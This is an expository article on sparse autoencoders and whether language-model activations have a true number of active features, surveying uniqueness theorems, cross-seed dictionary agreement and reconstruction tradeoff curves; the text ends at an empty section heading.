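# Do neural activations have a true number of active features?

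## What a true number of active features would mean

A language model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers and updates that list at every layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. In Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, it has 2,304 entries. A single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, because it tends to be large on many unrelated kinds of text. Researchers trying to explain what these models compute have therefore looked for better units. Since about 2023, a popular tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions.

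L0 is the average number of directions an SAE uses per token, and anyone who trains an SAE has to choose it, directly or indirectly. Most published work treats this choice as a tradeoff with no right answer, in which using more directions makes the reconstruction more accurate and using fewer makes it easier to interpret. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue instead that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong directions, and they estimate from experiments that the right L0 for Gemma-2-2b is near 200. Whether a right value can exist depends on what we count as the network's own units.

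### Concepts as directions

The usual starting point is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors. A direction that the network itself uses for one concept is a feature. At the token "Canada", to take an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the activation vector might be a sum of the features for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". In symbols, with g features in all,

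x = m₁f₁ + m₂f₂ + … + m_g f_g

where x is the activation vector, each f is a feature direction of length one, and each m is a magnitude that is zero or positive. Nearly all the m's are zero on any one token. The number that are not zero is the number of active features on that token, and its average over many tokens would be the true L0.

A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably handles many more concepts than that. It can still fit them in if the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement known as superposition. But reading off one feature then also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. This interference stays small when only a handful of features are active, but it would swamp the signal if thousands were. Sparsity is therefore part of what makes superposition workable.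 *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) includes sparsity in its formal version of the hypothesis, which requires that no input has more than K active features and that the magnitudes can be worked out from x alone.

The hypothesis has known exceptions. Some concepts appear to lie on circles inside language models. A circle takes up two dimensions, and the linear model doesn't determine whether such a concept counts as one feature or two.

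Even when the model fits perfectly, the number of active features depends on the dictionary, which is the set of directions available for describing vectors. Suppose a network represents "red" along one axis of a plane and "triangle" along the other, and a token that is both has the vector (3, 3). If the dictionary contains only the two axes, describing the vector takes three units of each, so the count is 2. If it also contains a diagonal direction halfway between them, labeled "red triangle", a single term of size 3√2 (about 4.24) along the diagonal gives exactly the same vector, so the count is 1.

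Other tokens can help decide between the two dictionaries. A strongly red and faintly triangular token, say (3, 1), can't be described with one term in either dictionary, because subtracting the diagonal's (1, 1) still leaves two units of "red". If the network's tokens mix "red" and "triangle" in all proportions, there is a case for two separate features. The vectors give no evidence of two features if "red" and "triangle" always appear together at equal strength.

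### How an SAE arrives at its L0

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns the activation vector x into a list a of latent activations, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximate copy x̂:

a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The W's are tables of learned weights and the b's are learned offsets. The function σ sets most entries of a to zero. Each entry of a belongs to one latent, whose direction is one column of W_dec. These columns form the SAE's dictionary. Apart from the offset, the second equation has the same form as the feature model, with latents in place of features. But training only rewards a close copy of x built from few active latents. It doesn't compare the latents with the network's features, which nobody has a list of, so a latent may or may not match a feature.

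Two numbers describe the result. L0 is the count of nonzero entries in a, averaged over tokens. Explained variance measures the quality of the copy:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared distance from x to x̂) / (mean squared distance from x to the average activation vector)

An SAE that returned the average vector for every token would score 0, and one that reproduced every vector perfectly would score 1. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report the fraction itself, which they call normalized mean squared error, so lower is better.

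SAE designs differ mostly in σ and in what the trainer has to fix beforehand. The older design uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds an L1 penalty to the training loss, equal to a coefficient λ times the sum of the latent activations. A larger λ drives more latents to zero, but the trainer finds out the resulting L0 only afterwards. Because the penalty depends on the size of the activations and not on their number, it also shrinks the ones that remain above zero, which is one reason Gao and colleagues replaced it with TopK. This rule, from Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is k by construction. BatchTopK instead keeps the b × k largest activations across a batch of b tokens, so k is only the average per token and can be a fraction. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold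 and sets any activation below it to zero. The thresholds are learned under a sparsity penalty, whose coefficient the trainer chooses.

Suppose that three latents have raw activations of 5, 4 and 0.5 on one token and 3, 0.4 and 0.3 on another. With k = 2, TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token, and 3 and 0.4 on the second. BatchTopK with the same k keeps the four largest of the six numbers, which leaves three active latents on the first token and one on the second. JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 leaves two on the first and one on the second, for an average L0 of 1.5. The counts differ even though the raw activations are the same, so an SAE's L0 depends at least partly on a setting that someone chose and is not by itself a measurement of the network.

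### Three claims under one name

Someone who speaks of the "true sparsity" of a network's activations may be claiming any of the following:

- The network uses a definite set of features, and on average so many of them are active per token.
- With a given dictionary, so many active latents are the fewest that reach a stated reconstruction error.
- Independent methods for choosing L0 all arrive at about the same value.

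The claim about the network's own features is the most ambitious. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the term "true L0" in this sense for synthetic data, where the experimenter decides which features fire and can count them. For a real language model, the claim presupposes that the features exist and that each is either on or off. Dorrell (2026) cautions in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that SAEs are built on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of parts, so what they find partly reflects that assumption. It is also difficult to draw the line between on and off. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) remark in their review of the mathematics of sparse codes, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, that real data can rarely be described with many exact zeros. If a network holds a thousand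 features at a strength of 0.001 on some token, counting the active features requires a cutoff, which the linear model does not supply.

The claim about the fewest latents is easier to make precise. Bruckstein and colleagues write it as the optimisation problem of finding a code with the fewest nonzero entries among all codes whose copy lies within a distance δ of x. The answer is a definite number for each token, but it also depends on the dictionary and on δ. At δ = 0 a typical vector needs as many terms as it has dimensions, which would be 2,304 for Gemma-2-2b, so the count becomes small only if we accept some error. For example, the token at (3, 1) has a squared length of 10, and leaving out "triangle" gives a squared error of 1, so the token has one active direction if we accept a 10 per cent error and two if we accept less.

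If the dictionary can also vary, the smallest possible number of active features is 1 for any network, so the number is meaningless. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could have a direction for every vector and reconstruct each one perfectly with one active latent, but that such an SAE would have no structure of interest.

An SAE also does not find the fewest latents for its own dictionary. That search is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time, and an SAE's encoder makes only a single pass. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) doubts that such a simple, nearly linear encoder can learn the usual solutions to the problem. The number of latents a trained SAE activates is an upper bound on the number its dictionary needs to reach the same error.

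The claim that different methods agree is the most modest, and the only one researchers can check on a real model without first fixing an error tolerance or knowing the features. Methods could agree even if the network has no discrete features, since several criteria might favour the same setting for practical reasons. Agreement is stronger evidence for the ambitious claim when the methods are more independent. Two procedures that start from SAEs of the same type, trained on the same text, share the assumptions Dorrell warns about and may agree for that reason.

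### When a sparse code is unique

With the dictionary held fixed, mathematics can settle part of the matter. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, studied when a vector has only one sparsest description. The condition that now carries their names uses a single property of the dictionary, its mutual coherence μ: the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. If a code with k active entries rebuilds x exactly, and

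k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

then every other code for x has more active entries.

To prove this, suppose two different codes rebuild the same vector. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of dictionary directions that adds up to zero, so those directions are linearly dependent. A small set of nearly perpendicular directions cannot be dependent. If all pairwise cosines are at most μ, a dependent set must contain at least 1 + 1/μ directions. The two codes together must therefore use at least that many, so if one uses fewer than half that number, the other must use more than half.

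In the red triangle example, both codes satisfy the condition. The dictionary with only the two axes has μ = 0, so there is no limit on k and the two-term code is the unique sparsest one. Adding the diagonal raises μ to 0.707, the cosine of 45 degrees, and lowers the bound on k to 1.21, which still covers the one-term code. Each count is provably correct for its dictionary, but the theorem doesn't determine which dictionary to use.

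The guarantee also turns out to be small at realistic sizes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b. That many directions cannot all be perpendicular in 2,304 dimensions, and a lower bound due to L. R. Welch gives the least possible overlap. For m directions in n dimensions,

μ ≥ √( (m − n) / (n(m − 1)) )

The reasoning goes by averages. Write the cosines between all pairs of directions into an m × m table, with ones on the diagonal. The table has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, and these sum to m, so the squares of all its entries must sum to at least m²/n. Taking away the m ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives the average squared cosine, and the largest cannot lie below the average. For Gemma this comes to

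μ ≥ √( 30,464 / (2,304 × 32,767) ) ≈ 0.0201

and (1 + 1/0.0201)/2 is about 25.4. The guarantee covers at most 25 active latents. (Makhzani and Frey quote the condition without the division by two, which would stretch it to 50, but the proof does not support that.)

Even the limit of 25 assumes that the directions are spread as evenly as geometry allows. With 32,768 random directions, the closest pair would have a cosine of roughly 0.125, and the guarantee would hold only up to 4 active latents. A trained dictionary is likely to have an even lower limit, because related concepts plausibly get related directions and μ depends only on the closest pair. A single pair of latents with a cosine of 0.5 lowers the limit to one active latent.

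An L0 of 200 is eight times the best case, but a code with that many active entries may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient and not necessary. Above the bound, μ alone does not determine whether it is. Bruckstein and colleagues give a sharper criterion based on the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Any code with fewer active entries than half the spark is the unique sparsest one. For a dictionary with random Gaussian entries, the spark is n + 1, the largest possible value, so in 2,304 dimensions uniqueness is guaranteed up to 1,152 active entries. However, computing the spark of a particular dictionary is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code.

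They also ran a simulation. They drew a random dictionary of 200 directions in 100 dimensions, with a coherence of 0.424, for which the Donoho–Elad condition covers only one active entry. They then built vectors from known sparse codes and tried to recover the codes with two standard algorithms: orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one direction at a time, and basis pursuit, which minimises the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Both found the true code for up to 26 active entries. For large random dictionaries with many more directions (m) than dimensions (n), the theoretical limit for basis pursuit is near n / (2 log(m/n)), with the natural logarithm. At Gemma's sizes this is roughly 430, because the formula is exact only as m/n grows without limit. 200 active latents would be well below that limit. But the limit may not apply to Gemma, because the result assumes random directions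 and, in effect, features that fire independently of one another.

The uniqueness result also requires exact reconstruction, and SAEs rebuild activation vectors only approximately. With a tolerance δ, it weakens to a stability result. If a code with k active entries lies within the tolerance and meets the Donoho–Elad condition, then the sparsest code within the tolerance differs from it by a squared distance of at most 4δ² / (1 − μ(2k − 1)), which is about 6.5δ² for μ = 0.0201 and k = 10. The two codes are therefore similar when the error is small. But a claim about true sparsity concerns the number of active entries, and the codes can differ in that number because a few small extra entries barely change the distance.

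### When the dictionary is unique

All of this takes the dictionary as given, but an SAE has to learn its dictionary from the activation vectors. Whether the vectors determine the directions is a separate question from whether the directions determine the code, and the red triangle example depended on the first question. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove that the vectors do determine the directions under fairly general conditions. Some or all of the original directions can be recovered from noisy data, even if the dictionary's size is overestimated.

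Peng and colleagues prove a result that bears more directly on the count. They assume that the network's activations are exact sums of at most K features, and that for every possible set of K features there are inputs on which their magnitudes vary freely. Under these assumptions, no well-behaved dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with a maximum below K features per input. A dictionary with fewer directions than the network has features must use at least 2K directions on some input. Their example is a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk, which takes "sidewalktree" plus a word for "no sidewalk". If the theorem's assumptions held, K would be a fact about the network. K is a maximum, whereas L0 is an average, but the average would also be a fact about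 the network if the features and codes were unique.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Every set of K features has to occur together, although a token is hardly ever French poetry and Python code at once. The reconstruction has to be exact. "Well-behaved" means that no small group of directions comes close to linear dependence. This excludes a dictionary with "red", "triangle" and a diagonal "red triangle", because three directions in one plane are always dependent. The theorem would therefore not apply to a network that did keep a separate direction for the combination in that plane. Peng and colleagues say that the theorem does not show that such features exist, and that one might take so strong a conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* says it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn in practice meet even the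 conditions for a unique code.

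## Agreement between separately trained dictionaries

An SAE starts training from random weights. If the activation vectors determine the network's features, two SAEs with different starting weights should learn the same dictionary, as long as both have the right width and sparsity. With the wrong settings, many dictionaries may do about equally well, and the two SAEs would probably learn different ones. A researcher could therefore train two SAEs at each of many settings and look for the setting where they agree, without knowing any of the features in advance.

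Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed this method in December 2022 in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report from the AI safety company Conjecture, where they then worked. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one.

### Mean maximum cosine similarity

The latents of an SAE come in no particular order, so latent 12 of one SAE may correspond to latent 7,305 of another. To compare two dictionaries anyway, the Conjecture team used mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). For each direction in dictionary A, we find the most similar direction in dictionary B and note the cosine between them. MMCS is the average of these cosines:

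MMCS(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ_{a in A} max_{b in B} cos(a, b)

where |A| is the number of directions in A.

Suppose A consists of the "red" axis (1, 0) and the "triangle" axis (0, 1), while B consists of (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The best match for "red" is (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8. "Triangle" has an exact match. MMCS(A, B) is therefore (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9.

When two dictionaries differ in width, their MMCS depends on which comes first. Let C contain both axes and the diagonal "red triangle". Every direction in A has an exact match in C, so MMCS(A, C) = 1. In the reverse order, the diagonal's best match in A has a cosine of 0.707, so MMCS(C, A) = (1 + 1 + 0.707)/3, or about 0.90. Even with a perfect score, two dictionaries can give different counts of active directions, as A and C did for the red triangle at (3, 3).

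### The 2022 grid of widths and penalties

The Conjecture team first tried the method on toy data. They drew 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions and built each activation vector by adding about five of them, each scaled by a magnitude between 0 and 1. Some features were active more often than others. They then trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty over a grid of widths and penalty coefficients.

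The team knew the features, so they could check which SAEs had found them. SAEs with 512 latents recovered the features when the L1 coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. SAEs up to eight times too wide also recovered nearly all of them, but wider SAEs needed larger coefficients. This was partly because the team divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents in the training loss, so doubling the width halved the penalty for activating any one latent. One of the researchers later regretted this choice because it made good settings harder to find.

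They then asked whether they could have located the good region without knowing the features. For this they compared each dictionary with all the wider ones, and they expected four cases:

- If both dictionaries have the right width, both learn the features and MMCS is as high as it can be.
- If the narrower one is too narrow, it learns only the commonest features or blends of several, so MMCS is lower.
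- If the narrower one is right and the other too wide, MMCS stays near its maximum, because it ignores the surplus latents of the wider dictionary.
- If both are too wide, the narrower one also has surplus latents, which have no good match and pull the average down.

MMCS should therefore peak where the narrower dictionary has the right width and the penalty is right too. On the toy data it did.

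The team also tried two other signs. The first was dead latents, which never fire and appeared only when the width or the penalty was too large. Among the dictionaries without dead latents, the one with the largest width and penalty had 512 latents and a penalty coefficient of 0.177, which was inside the good region. The second sign was "loss stickiness", in which the reconstruction error and the L1 term each stayed almost flat for a stretch as the coefficient rose. The SAEs recovered the features well where the two flat stretches overlapped.

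These signs give L0 only indirectly. The search picks a width and a penalty together, and we then measure L0 on the SAE it selects, so a mistake in the width can carry over into L0. For toy data we can compare the result with the known average of five, but for a language model we have no known value to compare it with.

The team next trained SAEs on their own six-layer, 31-million-parameter language model, using the 1,024 activations inside one of its feedforward layers. The grid looked quite different, with MMCS never above about 0.4, no dead latents even at 102,400 latents, and no clear peaks in the loss. The agreement plot had a faint band of higher values, but the band may have continued past the widest dictionary. The results therefore gave no best setting from which to take an L0. A cosine of 0.4 is still well above chance, since the highest cosine between a random direction in 1,024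 dimensions and 102,400 other random directions is only about 0.14.

The report lists several possible causes, including dictionaries that were too narrow, noise in the activations, and features that each span a range of directions instead of having a single one. One author later wrote that he strongly suspected too little training. This matters for the method because an undertrained SAE and a network without definite features could both produce a low MMCS.

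In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge repeated the experiment in *Minor sparse coding update* with a tiny language model whose main activation vector had only 16 entries. They also made the toy data harder by using eight features per dimension instead of two. The two grids now looked much more alike, although the authors no longer used loss stickiness as a sign. Agreement did not guarantee that each latent stood for one concept. In a random sample of 31 latents, the authors marked six as responding, or possibly responding, to several unrelated things.

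### How far dictionaries of language models agree

Later researchers mostly held the width and sparsity fixed and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained both on the same text in the same order. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

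The two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their latents. In a comparison of nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the others. Many of these unshared latents had clear interpretations, so they were not simply noise. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs usefully divide up the activations but do not list the features the model truly uses.

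Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful in *Position*. They also paired latents one to one, but reported the average absolute cosine of the pairs, which was 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. This figure and the 42 per cent measure different things. If 60 per cent of the latents matched perfectly and the rest had a cosine of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60 per cent of the latents would be shared.

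The difference in measures probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since about 83 per cent of the pairs in one comparison by Song and colleagues had a cosine above 0.58. Their setup was also more favourable to agreement. They used half as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose had found that narrower dictionaries agree more. They set no requirement for the encoder. They also tried many training settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical result.

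The two papers disagree more directly about which SAEs are most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were the most consistent. They attribute the low average agreement of their L1 SAEs to many latents that rarely fire. Rare latents also agreed less in their TopK SAEs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent.

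Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, agree with Paulo and Belrose. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, and estimated how often each latent reappears in another run. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contained a direction with a cosine of 0.7 or more to it. With 64 active latents per token, 52 per cent of the TopK latents were stable. An L1 SAE with an L0 of 62 reached 81 per cent, but it explained less of the variance (0.833, against 0.892 for TopK).

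### Agreement plotted against L0

If agreement reveals the right sparsity, it should peak at some L0. Song and colleagues expect such a peak and recommend training SAEs at several values of k to see where they agree. An SAE has to merge features or leave some out if k is too small, and if k is too large it can learn near-duplicates, which may differ between runs.

To support this, they trained TopK SAEs on toy data with eight active features per vector. The match between the learned directions and the true ones peaked at k = 8 and fell off more steeply below 8 than above. However, their plot shows only agreement with the true directions, so it doesn't test whether agreement between runs could be used as a substitute.

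The toy data also had only eight dimensions. Any eight linearly independent directions can rebuild every vector in that space, so the sparse codes were not unique. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish the number of active features from the number of dimensions.

Measurements on language models have shown no peak so far. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M at each of three values of k. They called a latent stable if both other runs contained a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table shows their results alongside those for GPT-2.

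| Source | Model | k | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 32 | 61.9% |
| | | 48 | 56.0% |
| | | 64 | 52.2% |
| | | 80 | 49.9% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 64 | 64.2% |
| | | 128 | 55.7% |
| | | 256 | 3.4% |

In both models, agreement falls as k rises, as Paulo and Belrose also found. Choosing k by the highest agreement would give 32 for GPT-2 and 64 for Pythia, the smallest value tested in each case. Agreement may peak at a lower k, but explained variance on GPT-2 rose from 0.862 to 0.902 between k = 32 and k = 80, so lowering k further would make the reconstruction worse.

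The collapse at k = 256 is hard to interpret. Pythia 70M's activation vectors have 512 dimensions, so this SAE used half as many active latents as dimensions. Only 21 per cent of its latents fired at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens. Lim and colleagues point out that inactive latents don't explain the whole drop, because only about 16 per cent of the active ones were stable. But an SAE that leaves four-fifths of its latents almost unused may have trained badly, in which case the collapse is weak evidence about how many features the model uses.

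The slope also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable portion hardly changed with L0 for JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2. It was 62.4 per cent at an L0 of 29, 62.0 per cent at 58 and 60.2 per cent at 93. If agreement measured how far L0 is from a true value for GPT-2, we would expect it to change with L0 more similarly for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs.

### Agreement without a true dictionary

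High agreement at a small k could arise because every SAE merges the same features. Suppose that most red things in the data are triangles and that an SAE can activate only one latent per token. The diagonal "red triangle" is then a good choice whatever the SAE's starting weights, so all the runs would learn it and agree perfectly, even if the network represents "red" and "triangle" separately. Song and colleagues allow for this when they warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean that k is too small.

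Runs can also agree because they were never independent. Archetypal SAEs, which build their dictionary directions from data points, had a reputation for being very stable across seeds. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this stability to the archetypal runs in the comparison all starting from the same decoder. It recommends plotting the distance between dictionaries throughout training, since runs can only converge if they start apart.

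Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed, so agreement among them is weak evidence for shared features. The experiments on Pythia and GPT-2 used different starting weights but kept the training data in the same order across runs. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes latents easier to match.

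When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, however, the stable portion collapsed. Agreement between SAEs trained on the real GPT-2 must therefore depend on something the model learned, not only on how the SAEs were trained. This could be a frequent combination of features as easily as a single feature.

### Disagreement despite a true dictionary

Disagreement between dictionaries does not show that true features are absent, either. In another toy experiment, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data made from 80 features. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched one another with an average of only 0.77. Because each SAE had twice as many latents as there were features, it had several good candidates for the same feature, and the extra latents differed from run to run.

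Some disagreement is due to incomplete training. The SAE loss has many local optima, as Paulo and Belrose stress, and different starting weights can lead to different ones. More training reduces this disagreement. On Pythia 70M, Lim and colleagues found that the share of stable latents rose from 15 to 76 per cent as training increased from 50 million to 1 billion tokens, leaving out latents that matched in only one of the two other runs.

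A better training method can also increase agreement between dictionaries. *Aligned Training* (2026) modifies the training procedure and reports a higher MMCS between seeds on Gemma-2-2b at k = 20, with the same width. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the most reproducible latents from many runs into a new SAE and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so ordinary training had missed a more stable dictionary of similar quality.

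The 0.7 cutoff also causes some of the disagreement. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a latent whose counterparts in two other runs had cosines of 0.65 and 0.79 with it. All three responded to the same pattern in text, but the cutoff would have counted the one at 0.65 as a different latent.

More training may never remove the remaining disagreement. In the GPT-2 experiments, about 8 per cent of latents still reappeared in almost no other run after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this kind of failure with toy data in 32 dimensions, made from 80 features in random directions and 20 features that all lay in one plane. Their SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 had only about a one in four chance of reappearing. A few directions are enough to build every vector in a plane, so the SAEs could fit the data about as well with other directions in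 the plane as with the original 20.

Something similar may happen in GPT-2, where the unstable latents of different runs covered much the same region of activation space but divided it differently. The number of active features in such a region would be ambiguous even if the SAEs were perfectly trained.

These unstable latents make up only a small part of L0. In the GPT-2 experiments with k = 64 and 16,384 latents, a stable latent fired on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average and an unstable one on 0.18 per cent. Multiplying these rates by the number of latents of each kind gives about 38 stable and 3 unstable active latents per token. The remaining 23 or so reappear in some runs but not in others. The figure of 38 depends on the chosen k and on the cutoffs for calling a latent stable, so it is not an estimate of the true L0.

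## Looking for a knee in the tradeoff curve

Another way to look for a natural L0 uses only the reconstruction error. A researcher trains SAEs at several sparsity settings and plots each one's error against its L0. If a network uses about 50 features per token, the first 50 or so latents should each remove a fair amount of error, and any further latents should remove little. The tradeoff curve would then have a sharp bend, called a knee or elbow, near 50.

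### When a knee must appear

In an idealised case a knee is certain. Suppose that the features are all at right angles to one another, that exactly K of them are active on every token, and that there is no noise. We give an SAE the correct dictionary and allow it k active latents per token. The best it can do is keep the k largest magnitudes, and its error is the sum of the squares of the rest:

error(k) = m²ₖ₊₁ + … + m²_K for k < K

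error(k) = 0 for k ≥ K

where m₁ is the largest magnitude on the token, m₂ the second largest, and so on. If K is 5 and every magnitude is 1, the error falls from 100 per cent of the squared length to 80, 60, 40, 20 and then 0, where it stays. The knee is at 5, the true L0.

The knee is harder to see if the features' magnitudes differ. With three active features of magnitude 3, 2 and 1, the squares are 9, 4 and 1. One latent leaves 36 per cent of the squared length unexplained, two leave 7 per cent and three leave none. The curve bends most sharply at one latent, even though three features are active.

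The position of the knee can also depend on whether every token has the same number of active features. Suppose half the tokens have two and the other half have eight, all of magnitude 1, so the true L0 is 5 on average. The curve for a TopK SAE with the correct dictionary bends at 2 and again at 8. It doesn't bend at 5, where 30 per cent of the squared length is still missing from the reconstruction. A BatchTopK SAE with the same dictionary would reach zero error at 5, because it can give two latents to some tokens and eight to the others.

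Noise keeps the error above zero beyond K and gives extra latents something to fit, so the knee is clear only if the noise is much weaker than the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that below the true L0, a trained SAE can reconstruct toy data better than the correct dictionary can, so its tradeoff curve may also have a shallower bend.

### Smooth curves in practice

An early search for a knee appears in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with different L1 coefficients on small language models and consistently found a smooth tradeoff. They took the missing knee as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition, but added that confirming this would take many more experiments.

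Gao and colleagues studied the curve on a much larger scale. They took activation vectors from a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4, scaled each to length one, and trained TopK SAEs with different widths n and active counts k until the error had almost stopped falling. They then fitted one formula to the normalized mean squared error:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

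with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

The first term is the part of the error that a wider dictionary can remove. It shrinks as n^(−0.16) at k = 32 and as n^(−0.28) at k = 512, so extra width helps more when more latents are active. The second term, known as the irreducible term, is about 0.267 × k^(−0.085). It doesn't depend on n, so it would remain however wide the dictionary became.

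For a dictionary with 131,072 latents, the formula gives the following errors (each figure is rounded separately).

| k | Removable by width | Irreducible | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 64 | 0.187 | 0.188 | 0.374 |
| 128 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
| 256 | 0.135 | 0.167 | 0.302 |
| 512 | 0.115 | 0.157 | 0.272 |

Each doubling of k cuts the error by about 10 per cent, and no doubling stands out. At any width above about 490 latents, the formula gives a lower error for every increase in k, so choosing k by error alone would mean choosing the largest k available.

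A formula of this shape can't have a sharp knee, so the better it fits, the stronger the evidence against one. Gao and colleagues describe their scaling laws as clean, and their plot covers values of k from 32 to 512. If GPT-4 had used about 200 features of similar strength per token, with little else in the vectors, the errors at 256 and 512 should have been small and nearly equal. A weaker bend between two of the tested values could have gone unnoticed.

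The researchers expected the error to approach zero as n grew, because a wide enough SAE can reconstruct everything, but the fit was substantially better with the irreducible term. In the conference version of the paper, they hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, possibly including some pure noise. To test SAEs on noise, they trained them with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries. The error fell only as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 activations of the same size. At those rates, halving the error would take about 14 times as many latents on GPT-2 and about 34 million times as many on noise.

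The fitted irreducible term keeps falling as k increases. We might expect it to level off at some k if it were simply noise left over once an SAE had enough latents for all the true features. The decline is so slow, however, that halving the term would require about 3,500 times as many active latents. That is far outside the range where the formula applies, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

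Error also falls smoothly with width in SAEs trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole passages. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that, at fixed k, the error fell as a power of the width with an exponent between 0.12 and 0.18. The exponent rose with k, as it does in the GPT-4 formula.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with 8,192 latents on Pythia-160M at five sparsity penalty weights. As the weight rose from 0.4 to 1.8, the number of active latents (L0) fell sevenfold, from about 160 to about 23, and explained variance fell from 0.75 to 0.53 along a single curve.

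This is only indirect evidence about activations, because the dictionaries describe the model's weights. The model scores each token in its vocabulary as a possible next token using a row of weights specific to that token, and He and colleagues fitted one dictionary to these rows at 32 points during training. L0 here counts the latents active for one row at one of those points. The sweep was meant to check the method rather than find a knee, and its five settings would be too few to locate a subtle one.

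### Other measures of quality

Gao and colleagues also tested the latents themselves, because lower reconstruction error was not their final aim for the SAEs. They did much of this testing on SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries.

In one test, Gao and colleagues checked whether an SAE had latents for concepts that people expect a model to represent. They collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, about things like a text's language or a person's occupation, and for each task found the single latent that best predicted the answer. Results improved as k rose and then got worse, so the best k was in the middle of the range. But they acknowledge that the test is quite noisy and relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

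Another test described each latent by the short token patterns that activate it, such as a phrase with one word left open. These descriptions generally worked best for wide dictionaries with few active latents, so this test favours a small k.

A larger k did better on a third test. The researchers switched off one latent at a time and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed, at that position and later ones. They hypothesised that natural features have narrow effects, so they wanted each latent to affect few scores. They measured this with (L1/L2)², where L1 is the sum of the absolute changes and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. If ten scores change equally and the rest stay the same, the result is 10. The effects became narrower as k rose, but broadened again at k = 512.

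Together these tests don't single out one k.

### Bends with other causes

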